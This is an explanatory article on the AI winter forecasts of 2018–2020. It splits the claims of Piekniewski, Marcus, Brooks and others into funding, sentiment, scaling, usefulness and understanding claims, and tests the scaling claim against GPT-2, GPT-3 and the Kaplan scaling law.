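# GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as tests of the AI winter forecasts of 2018–2020

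## AI winters, deep learning and the mood of 2018

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. Most histories count two, one in the mid-1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Between January 2018 and December 2020, several researchers and journalists warned that a third was near, mainly because deep learning, the method behind most of the decade's progress in AI, seemed to them to be stalling. In the same three years, the American company OpenAI presented GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

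### The two earlier winters

The first AI winter followed very large promises. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) dates it from the mid-1970s to 1980. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years. The programs of the time could solve toy problems but ran out of time or memory on realistic ones. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and found that no part of it had produced "the major impact that was then promised", a line that *NLP Meets the World* (2025) repeats in its account of the cuts. British support for AI collapsed. In the same year the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (DARPA from then on), from funding work without a direct military use. The restriction mattered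 a great deal because DARPA and other defence units supplied most of the federal money for AI, according to the National Academies.

AI funding recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The best-known configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC estimated that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Senator estimates that annual investment in expert systems had reached about $1 billion by 1985. Some researchers were already nervous. At a 1984 conference panel, printed as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, five years later, the military's autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", the start-ups all fail, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott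 added that some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, but thought even a milder version unlikely.

Much of it happened. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain. By 1989, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its own. DARPA dropped its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing funding elsewhere, and the market for expert-system software collapsed. The historian Thomas Haigh, who recounts these events in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), describes a two-decade slump.

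In the usual account, both episodes combined technical disappointment with a loss of funding. Haigh doubts that the earlier one was a winter. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), he points out that the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the coldest years. A few elite laboratories lost military contracts while the wider field kept growing. If Haigh is right, funding and interest can move in opposite directions, and a forecast of "winter" that does not specify which will fall is ambiguous.

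### Deep learning in plain words

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The last layer gives the answer, such as a score for each digit from 0 to 9 when reading handwriting. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, or adjustable numbers, and a network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, had 60 million parameters and was trained on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories. The New York University psychologist Gary Marcus gives these figures in his critique *Deep Learning* (2018).

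Training is the process that sets the parameters. They start out random, so the first answers are worthless. The training program shows the network an example with a known answer and measures the error. An algorithm, back-propagation, then works out how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and each parameter takes a small step in the direction that reduces it:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

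The program repeats this over very many examples. For image recognition, people usually have to label the pictures with the right answers. A language model doesn't need labels, because the next word in the text is the answer.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of examples, and it costs money in chips and electricity. Part of the argument in 2018 was about whether ever larger amounts of compute still improved results.

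A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed method of marking, so that different systems can be compared on the same task. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was such a benchmark for vision. However, a system can score well on a benchmark by using shortcuts. Marcus cites an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages. When they added a distracting sentence to each passage, one that a reader who understood the passage would hardly have noticed, the networks' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

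Marcus's general explanation for such failures went back to an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for instance. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example required a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate well between their training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them, and he thought the much larger networks of 2018 had the same weakness. His networks had at most three layers, so the experiment could not show what a network thousands of times larger, trained on far more varied data, would do.

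### Why people spoke of winter in 2018

Self-driving cars were the most visible application promised for deep learning outside the laboratory, but by 2018 they were falling behind schedule. Tesla's Elon Musk had said in 2015 that fully autonomous cars would arrive in 2018, and General Motors was aiming for 2019. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Critics feared that investors who lost faith in the cars would lose faith in AI as a whole, a sequence Marcus had described two months before the crash.

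In the summer of 2018, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* that launching self-driving cars in the early 2020s would require human safety drivers to intervene over 60% less often each year. Actual improvement was around 20% in some years and in single digits in others. In October, *AI winter*, an update by the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski (2018) to a widely read post from May, quoted a Reuters investigation in which a source at General Motors complained that "nothing is on schedule". The update also relayed a remark by François Chollet, who created a popular deep learning library, that about a hundred times as many people worked on deep learning as in 2014, and that progress looked to him slower than at any time in five years.

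None of this had yet affected funding or conference attendance. Piekniewski himself noted that tickets for the field's largest conference sold out within minutes that year. He treated enthusiasm as a lagging indicator that would stay high for a while after the technical trouble began. That view is reasonable, and the late 1980s offer some support for it, but it also means that high attendance could not count as evidence against the forecast in the short run.

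### The window in dates

The main forecasts and the three results fall in this order:

- **1 January 2018:** The roboticist Rodney Brooks publishes a list of dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel.
- **January 2018:** Marcus publishes his critique of deep learning, with a warning that excessive hype could bring another winter.
- **28 May 2018:** Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, forecasts a winter and treats the Uber crash as the heaviest blow so far.
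- **25 January 2019:** MIT Technology Review's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019) suggests that the era of deep learning is ending.
- **14 February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- **January 2020:** BBC News reports on researchers who think a winter, or at least a cooler season, may be close.
- **28 May 2020:** OpenAI publishes the paper on GPT-3.
- **June 2020:** The Economist runs a special report on the limits of AI.
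- **30 November 2020:** The organisers of CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test of protein structure prediction, announce AlphaFold 2's results.

### What makes a forecast scorable

Readers can judge whether a forecast came true only if it specifies an event and a date. An undated forecast of an AI winter cannot be proved wrong, because the winter could still come later.

A stated probability also helps, because forecasters are rarely certain and a guess should not get the same mark as a firm conviction. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If no winter comes, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.81, and one who gave it 5% scores 0.0025. A forecast of "fairly likely" can't be scored this way, because one reader will take it as 60% and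 another as 90%.

A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the conditions fixed in advance that decide whether the event has occurred. These are harder to write than they look. Just before Brooks published his list of predictions, he remarked on Twitter that when people last went to the Moon, they did it without AI or machine learning. Respondents objected that the Apollo spacecraft relied on Kalman filtering, a statistical method for estimating a position from noisy measurements, and that this was machine learning. Brooks thought the objection absurd, because a Kalman filter keeps nothing that it could apply to a later problem. But the exchange convinced him that people would argue over whether a predicted event had happened, and he tried to word his predictions with such disputes in mind.

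In Brooks's list, "NET 2023" means no earlier than 2023, so the prediction fails if the event happens sooner. "BY 2020" means by that date, so the prediction fails if the event has not happened by then. Some entries have both, which makes a window, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050. He has also scored the list publicly, for instance in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021). He did not attach probabilities, so a prediction he thought nearly certain looks the same as one he thought slightly better than even. Some vagueness also remains despite the dates. One entry predicts that by 2020 the popular press will start running stories that the era of deep learning is over, but it doesn't specify how many stories would count, and it concerns press coverage rather than progress in deep learning itself.

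The clearest definition of an AI winter came in 2023, after the 2018–2020 period. Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, defined one as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, and put the chance of one happening by 2030 at 5%. Testing this forecast would still require choosing a data series and deciding whether to measure the fall from one year to the next or from a peak.

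Grunewald also granted that the definition's 50% threshold might catch episodes that did not feel much like a winter, and noted that corporate investment in AI seems to have dropped by 49% between 2014 and 2015, in the middle of what is generally remembered as a boom. A single large acquisition can inflate one year's total and make the next year's look like a collapse. The definition also leaves out interest in AI, the half of the usual definition that Haigh's membership figures bear on. It is still useful for judging the forecasts of 2018 to 2020, though none of the forecasters had agreed to it. A 50% fall is a lenient test for a predicted collapse, so a forecast that fails it is hard to defend as a forecast about money.

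## Finding what was predicted and splitting it into claims

The forecasts of 2018 to 2020 appeared in blog posts, an academic paper, tweets, conference talks and magazine interviews. Most mixed remarks about the technology with remarks about money and mood, so scoring has to start from the original texts. A scorer picks out each sentence that could turn out false, notes how sure the writer was and whether the prediction has a deadline, and ignores the surrounding complaints.

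The word "winter" also covers several claims. AIhub (2020), a website about AI research, brought seven experts together in March 2020 to discuss whether another winter was near. Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt said the word could mean that overheated expectations cool, funding falls, or progress stops. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University replied that it usually refers to funding, and that a drop in government money would be the serious sign. Most of the panel did not expect a winter. Michael Littman of Brown University had been more worried earlier, but thought the large-scale use of AI now protected the field from the worst outcomes.

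"Progress stops" is still too broad for scoring, because the critics gave different reasons why it would. Dividing it by reason gives five claims in all:

- The funding claim: money and jobs for AI will fall sharply.
- The sentiment claim: researchers, press and public will lose faith in deep learning.
- The scaling claim: much larger networks and more compute will not give qualitatively better results.
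- The usefulness claim: the leading laboratories' results are confined to games and will not carry over to practical problems.
- The understanding claim: deep learning alone will not give reliable reasoning or language understanding.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. A researcher might think that deep learning will never understand language and still expect investment to double, because a technology can make money without understanding language. The winter forecasters usually assumed that technical disappointment would reduce excitement, which would then reduce funding. Erich Grunewald's *The Prospect of an AI Winter* does not count lower excitement as a winter unless funding also falls.

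### Piekniewski's post of May 2018

In his post of 28 May 2018, Piekniewski wrote that on the surface nothing had changed, and companies were still filling their press releases with AI. But he thought that sentiment had "quite considerably declined", citing how often Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher and entrepreneur, tweeted. Ng had averaged 0.80 tweets a day in 2016, 0.67 in 2017 and 0.26 in the first months of 2018. This is weak evidence, because the same data show an average of only 0.32 in 2015, during the boom. This part of the post is the sentiment claim, which describes the mood at the time he wrote.

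He then wrote that DeepMind had shown nothing breathtaking since AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Even that had not excited him much, because it used so much compute and had "applicability to games only". He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room. He also mentioned articles claiming that Google did not know what to do with DeepMind, whose results had turned out less practical than expected.

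That is the usefulness claim. Read strictly, it describes what DeepMind had done by May 2018, so later events could not make it false. But the reason Piekniewski gave a few paragraphs later implies a forecast. He argued that systems like AlphaGo Zero need so much data that only a simulator can supply it, and that the real world is not a simulator. If he was right, DeepMind should have kept struggling outside games.

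Piekniewski offered much less evidence about funding. He wrote that prominent researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France to secure their future grants, and that Yann LeCun had stepped down as Facebook's head of AI research to become its chief AI scientist. He inferred from this that interest in such research at Google and Facebook was "slowly winding down", though he called these early signs "just the body language". This inference is the closest the post comes to a claim about corporate funding, and he gave no figures to support it.

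Piekniewski argued most carefully for the scaling claim. Under the heading "Deep learning (does not) scale", he started from AlexNet's roughly 60 million parameters and supposed that models a thousand times larger probably existed by 2018. He asked whether they were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred. His evidence was an OpenAI chart of the compute used for well-known systems. He judged that progress in image recognition had levelled off at around ten times AlexNet's compute, and that by a hundred times there was little left to gain. The systems that used the most compute were those that played games. So he asked whether anyone could train "a 1000x bigger AlexNet" in days and get qualitatively better results, and answered "Apparently not". He concluded that more compute helps little without at least ten times more data, which in practice only simulated games could provide.

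The claim has no date, but it has a usable size of a thousand AlexNets, or 60 billion parameters. Piekniewski does not define "qualitatively better", and his evidence comes from a single task, ImageNet. He thought AlexNet had essentially solved ImageNet, and a benchmark with little room left for improvement cannot show large gains.

The condition about data matters more. Piekniewski claimed that size and compute achieve little without far more data, and that such data exists only inside simulators. Finding a huge supply of real data could refute the second claim without refuting the first. He did not claim that larger networks never help, and a scorer who drops the condition turns a fairly careful claim into a careless one that is easier to refute.

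The longest part of the post is about self-driving cars. Besides the Uber crash, Piekniewski discussed Nvidia's attempt to train a network to go straight from camera image to driving action. He wrote that, according to California's official reports, Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without a person taking over. He blamed a general weakness of networks trained on images, which is that they can always find accidental patterns because images have so many thousands of dimensions. Some of these patterns hold across enough images to make the network seem to understand what it sees. He proposed a different paradigm, in which a system learns by predicting everything it is about to perceive. His argument is a version of the understanding claim. Language models also learn by predicting their input, which is text, so his proposal was closer to them than his criticism of image classifiers suggests.

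Piekniewski predicts the winter itself only in his last paragraph. He compared it to a stock market crash, "impossible to tell precisely when it happens" but almost certain to happen at some point. He saw signs of a huge decline in deep learning and probably in AI as a whole. He had "no idea" how deep it would be or what would follow, but was "fairly positive" that it was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later". He was therefore surer that a winter would come than that it would come soon. A reader who remembers only the title, *AI winter is well on its way*, will think he expressed more confidence about the timing than he did.

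In his October update, Piekniewski complained that some readers had misunderstood him as saying that the hype was already declining, when he regarded hype as a lagging indicator. The complaint is only half fair, since his May post did say that sentiment was declining. In his restated forecast, the hype was cracking, particularly around self-driving cars, and another winter would result. He set no firm deadline, but expected the bubble to take "a while" to deflate and thought the next six months would be "particularly interesting".

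The update also contains a smaller, rarely quoted forecast about "software 2.0", the idea that people will train computers where they used to program them. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, had been promoting it. Piekniewski compared it to the expert systems of the 1980s and was "pretty certain" that it would share their fate. This forecast has no date either, but it is easier to check than a forecast of a general winter because it concerns a particular idea. Piekniewski had also noted that the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was still unsolved, but on 1 November he added a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently solved it.

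### Marcus on the limits of deep learning

Marcus's paper of January 2018 often appears beside Piekniewski's post as a forecast of winter, but most of it is about something else. Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning:

1. It needs far more data than people do. Told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21, a person can use the word at once.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. A system that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height.
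3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where the answer is not in the text.
5. It is opaque, with up to billions of parameters that mean nothing to a human reader.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
7. It has no inherent way to tell causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a stable world. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, did well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season.
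9. Its answers are not fully trustworthy. One network took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
10. It is difficult to engineer with, because good results in one setting guarantee little in another.

Marcus wrote "thus far" in nine of the ten headings. Those nine describe limits of the field at the end of 2017, so a system that overcame one of them in 2020 would not show that he had been wrong in 2018. His forecast was about what overcoming the limits would require. In the abstract, he suggested that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems. He most favoured combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit variables and rules.

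His most famous phrase is that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He added that he had anticipated this in 2012, and his evidence is the list of concerns. Network size plays only a small part in the argument. Adding units and layers had not helped when his 1997 networks failed on odd numbers. But he also wrote that with infinite data and infinite compute there might be little need for any other technique. He objected that the real world never supplies enough data to cover every case, so a network will sooner or later meet something too far from its training examples. This makes "wall" mainly an understanding claim, with a scaling claim implied.

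LeCun and others hoped that networks could learn without human labels, for example by predicting the next frame of a video. Marcus thought this useful but did not expect it to solve the problems on his list, because the resulting systems would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables. He saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". GPT-2 and GPT-3 apply the same method to text, so checking this sentence against them tests Marcus's view better than checking the remark about the wall.

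He also proposed challenges that would show real progress, such as watching any video and answering open questions about it, passing a school science test that requires reasoning, carrying skills from one game to another, or assembling furniture from instructions. He gave these no dates, but they are close to being resolution criteria. The paper also includes smaller tests, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, or whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

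Marcus discussed another AI winter in only part of one short section, on the risks of hype. He called it one of the biggest risks of overselling AI. If driverless cars disappointed as chatbots had, he wrote, the whole field "could be in for a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". This warning covers both the funding claim and the sentiment claim, but it is conditional, hedged with "could", and undated. His "own largest fear" was that researchers would get stuck improving one accessible kind of model and neglect riskier ideas, which could happen even while funding kept growing. He also wrote that deep learning was not likely to disappear, "nor should it".

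### Brooks's list

Brooks complained that pundits who make predictions about AI carry no responsibility for being right or wrong. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) tried to take that responsibility by dating his predictions, up to 1 January 2050, when he would be 95. The list has three tables, on self-driving cars, on robotics and AI, and on space travel. Each row has a prediction, a date and a comment. The date takes one of the forms already described: NET, BY, both together, or NIML.

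Eleven of the fourteen rows on robotics and AI have a NET ("no earlier than") date or the NIML ("not in my lifetime") mark, so they fail if the predicted development arrives early. Surprising results in 2019 or 2020 could have proved many of them wrong at once.

Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had already developed. If nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, he put it a long way off, even if physics allowed it. He considered a prototype still a long way from use. He expected a technology fairly soon only if people already used some version of it at scale and the remaining work was gradual improvement. For the same reason, he split several rows into stages, with one date for a laboratory demonstration and later ones for products. For driverless taxis, he required a business that could sustain itself, not just a demonstration, since demonstrations had been running for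 thirty years.

Some entries in the list are less firm. Next to one on what venture capitalists would demand of start-ups, Brooks admitted that there would be "no way to know when things change exactly". The text around the tables is even looser. In it, he wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time" and that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, a figure he admitted making up.

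None of the fourteen rows contains a prediction of a winter or a fall in funding. The closest prediction is in the comments under the post. LeCun wrote there that deep learning would not go away and compared it to the heat engine, an idea that outlived the steam engine. Brooks agreed that the new techniques were "here to stay", but he predicted that the "hype bubble around them" would burst and that another would form around something new in a few years. As an indicator, he suggested that applicants to the top graduate schools would mention the new thing more often than deep learning. This is a sentiment claim, and it could be true even if AI funding rose every year.

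### Critics mistaken for forecasters

Many of the others in the debate were researchers who thought deep learning had limits. People often wrongly assume that anyone who thought this was predicting an AI winter.

At the end of 2017, Chollet said that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems where it had transformed the results. His examples were vision and speech, not language. Marcus quoted this remark at the start of his paper. In 2018, Chollet tweeted about the slowest progress in five years. Piekniewski reproduced the full tweet as a sign of changing sentiment, including the words "as I see it" and the ending, "Time for something new". Chollet was describing the recent past and asking for new research. He did not mention funding, and his call for new research does not suggest that he expected funding for it to disappear.

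In December 2019 Wired quoted Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice president for AI, as saying that "at some point we're going to hit the wall", and that in many ways the field already had. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) reported that he had explained the problem more fully on stage in July, when he was worried about cost. An OpenAI analysis had found that the compute behind the leading systems was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, and at constant prices, an experiment that costs $1 million would cost $1 billion three years later. Pesenti said companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for a single experiment. But he also said "we still see gains with increase of compute", and expected further gains at a slower pace.

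So Pesenti and Piekniewski disagreed about scaling, although both sound like sceptics. Piekniewski thought a much larger network would not be much better, while Pesenti thought it would be better but that soon nobody would be able to pay for it. A large, expensive network that worked well would contradict Piekniewski's claim and fit Pesenti's claim that larger networks are better. Whether it contradicted Pesenti's claim about affordability would depend on how much the network cost.

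Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, was misrepresented most. In a keynote at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, in December 2019, he compared his field to "the dog who caught the car". The Wired reporter Tom Simonite explained that deep learning had quickly solved some old problems but did not seem well suited to many of those that remained. *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* (2019), an opinion piece in Mind Matters by the software architect Brendan Dixon, presented this as researchers admitting that "the end is near". Dixon had predicted a winter a year earlier and took the conference as confirmation.

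In the talk, Agüera y Arcas set out a research programme in front of thousands of colleagues. AIhub's *Watch the invited talks (and much more) from #NeurIPS2019* (2019) gives its title as *Social Intelligence*. Wyle (2019), in *NeurIPS 2019 in Vancouver*, an attendee's account, praises it as a proposal to simulate neurons, evolution and animal learning more deeply, and to build systems from simple memory units that learn how to learn. Agüera y Arcas's remark belongs under the understanding claim only if one accepts Simonite's explanation of it.

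### Headlines mistaken for forecasts

The other common error is to score a headline as if it were a forecast. In a January 2020 headline, the BBC asked whether the field was on the cusp of an "AI winter". *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?* (Mind Matters, 2020) reprinted passages from the article. In them, the reporter Sam Shead wrote that the hype "might be about to start cooling off", Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University spoke of a "general feeling of plateau", and Marcus spoke of a growing realisation that current techniques could "only carry us so far". These are remarks about mood and technical limits, and nobody in those passages predicted that funding would collapse.

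The Economist's special report of June 2020 is similar. It described businesses that found AI hard to adopt and expensive to train, but thought another full winter unlikely. The gap between headline and text was widest in *AI Winter Sets In*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. The article played on the fear of a winter, noting that DeepMind had cost its parent company $570 million as of 2018 and that some observers thought the expense might shake confidence across the industry. But it found "little sign of impending winter". Anyone who counted forecasts by title alone would wrongly include it as a prediction of a winter.

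### Robin Hanson's 20%

Misreporting can also lead readers to believe in a forecast that nobody made. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, the George Mason University economist argued that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones, in which people had also pointed to impressive demonstrations as their main evidence. He used the comparison to support his view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

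That December, *Another AI Winter?* (2019), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, attributed to Hanson a prediction that the number of DeepMind employees would fall 20% over the next year. It would have been the most precise funding forecast of the period. When the post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Another AI winter*, one reader calculated that this meant about 170 people, put the chance below 15% and offered a bet.

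Hanson then corrected the report in the comments. The organisers of the Foresight Institute weekend had asked each speaker for a topic that participants could forecast. He had chosen DeepMind's staff numbers because people could check them within a year and they were relevant to larger questions. He wrote that offering the topic was "NOT the same" as predicting the decline. The post's author had thought Hanson implied a chance of at least 50%, but could not recall him clearly saying so, and added a note to the post. The question had a number and a deadline, but Hanson gave no probability, so it cannot count towards his forecasting record.

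Commenters also disagreed about what a 20% cut would have meant. One thought that DeepMind might shed staff who worked on applications and concentrate on research, which would be little evidence for or against a winter. Another replied that cuts to applied work were what a winter would look like, since a bust begins when people stop applying the fashionable method everywhere, as they do in a boom.

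The same post, *Another AI Winter?*, includes its author's own forecast for the next five years or so: a 10% chance that AI clearly declines overall, a 40% chance that it clearly does not, and a 50% chance that the answer is ambiguous. Neither Piekniewski nor Marcus had put a number on the chance of a winter. Giving half the probability to an ambiguous outcome is candid, but it makes the forecast hard to score, because whether the outcome is ambiguous will itself be a matter of opinion. The author was more confident about compute, and was willing to bet that AI researchers would spend more on it in 2024 than in 2019.

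### The statements sorted

The table puts each statement under the claim it fits best. Chollet's tweet fits none of them well. It is under scaling because he reported that far more effort was producing less progress, although he counted people rather than compute.

| Source | Statement | Claim | Date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2018 | Entries on press coverage, investors' demands and the next big idea | Sentiment | Yes |
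| Brooks, January 2018 | Entries on robots and conversational agents | Understanding | Yes |
| Brooks, January 2018 | The hype bubble around deep learning will burst | Sentiment | Only "in a few years" |
| Marcus, January 2018 | Deep learning may be approaching a wall | Understanding, with scaling implied | No |
| Marcus, January 2018 | General intelligence will need other techniques as well | Understanding | No |
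| Marcus, January 2018 | If driverless cars disappoint, AI could face a sharp downturn | Funding and sentiment | No |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | A 1,000-times-larger AlexNet would not be qualitatively better | Scaling | No |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | Extra compute buys little without far more data | Scaling | No |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | DeepMind's results apply only to games | Usefulness | No |
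| Piekniewski, May 2018 | Networks only seem to understand images, and AI needs a new paradigm | Understanding | No |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | Google's and Facebook's interest is winding down | Funding | No |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | A winter is coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later" | Funding and sentiment | No |
| Piekniewski, October 2018 | Hype lags behind events, and the bubble will take a while to deflate | Sentiment | No |
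| Piekniewski, October 2018 | "Software 2.0" will go the way of expert systems | Sentiment | No |
| Chollet, 2018 | Progress is the slowest in five years | Scaling, loosely | No |
| Pesenti in VentureBeat, July 2019 | Compute still brings gains but cannot keep growing tenfold a year | Scaling, through cost | No |
| Pesenti in Wired, December 2019 | The field will hit a wall, and in many ways already has | Scaling | No |
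| Agüera y Arcas in Wired, December 2019 | Deep learning does not seem suited to many remaining problems | Understanding | No |
| Robin Hanson, late 2019 | DeepMind's staff falls 20% in a year (a question, not his prediction) | Funding | Yes |
| *Another AI Winter?*, December 2019 | 10% chance of a clear decline in AI | Funding and sentiment | Yes, about five years |
| BBC, January 2020 | The hype may be about to cool | Sentiment | No |
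| The Economist, June 2020 | Businesses are meeting AI's limits, but a full winter is unlikely | Usefulness and sentiment | No |

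## Testing the scaling claim against GPT-2 and GPT-3

The scaling claim is the easiest of the five to test because Piekniewski specified a size of a thousand AlexNets, or 60 billion parameters. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model almost three times that large, two years to the day after his post. The remaining questions are whether GPT-3 was qualitatively better than smaller networks and whether its training data was the kind he thought only simulators could supply.

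### Training a network to predict text

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer then revises each list by mixing in information from earlier tokens. A mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token counts. For example, in "Anna left the cake in the oven until it burned", the numbers for "it" should draw heavily on those for "cake". After the last layer, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

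During training, the network assigns a probability to each token in a stretch of real text, given the tokens before it, and back-propagation adjusts the parameters to make that text more probable (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*).

The measure of how poor the predictions were is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The network receives the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The overall figure is an average over all the tokens in a text:

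loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

Researchers also call this number cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the network's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

### Setting a task in the prompt

Nothing in this procedure is specific to translation or arithmetic. Before GPT-2, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. They can instead describe the task in the prompt, the text that the network has to continue. If the prompt is an instruction to translate into French followed by an English sentence, a network that predicts text well enough will most likely continue with a French sentence.

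A prompt with only an instruction is zero-shot, one with a single worked example is one-shot, and one with several examples is few-shot. For GPT-3, few-shot usually meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the network could take in at once. The examples don't change the network's parameters, so they have no effect on the next user's prompt. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this way of setting tasks in-context learning. On multiple-choice tests, researchers compared the probabilities the network gave to the options and took the highest, so the network didn't have to write an answer.

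### GPT-2

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). OpenAI built this dataset, called WebText, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only those whose links had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. This was an easy way to find pages that somebody had thought worth reading.

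GPT-2 had about 25 times as many parameters as AlexNet, far below Piekniewski's threshold, so it could not refute his claim by itself. It showed that one network could attempt many tasks without training for any of them. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text for testing language models, it reached a perplexity of 35.8, the best zero-shot result until GPT-3. It could also translate between French and English to some extent, even though OpenAI had filtered out pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French.

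GPT-2 answered questions poorly. It got 4% right on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage. By 2020 the best fine-tuned systems scored more than 35 points higher on CoQA. A sceptic who saw GPT-2's scores in 2019 could reasonably have called it a curiosity.

### A law for the benefits of size

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for how much a larger network helps. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on an enlarged version of WebText and measured their loss on text held back from training. When a network had plenty of data and enough training, its loss followed a power law:

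L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that first turn tokens into numbers, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. For a model of GPT-2's size, N is roughly 1.5 × 10⁹, and the formula gives a loss of 2.30. For a model ten times larger, it gives 1.93, which means the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rises from 10% to about 14.5%. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of about 16% regardless of the starting size. The absolute values depend on how the program splits text into tokens, so only the ratio has a general meaning.

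A rise from 10% to 14.5% for ten times the parameters is small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same exponents as diminishing returns, since each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. In 2018, Piekniewski asked whether a network a thousand times larger was a thousand times as capable. The formula, which he didn't have then, would have supported his doubt, since a thousandfold increase in model size multiplies the loss by 0.59.

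But Piekniewski had also argued that the gains soon level off. Kaplan and colleagues found no levelling off as their models grew about a millionfold. They acknowledged that the curve must flatten eventually, because the loss can't go below zero. Language is also partly unpredictable, so the real floor should be above zero. The law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their Chinchilla model includes this floor as a separate term, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating any such law as a local fit to measurements, because the slope can change from one range to another.

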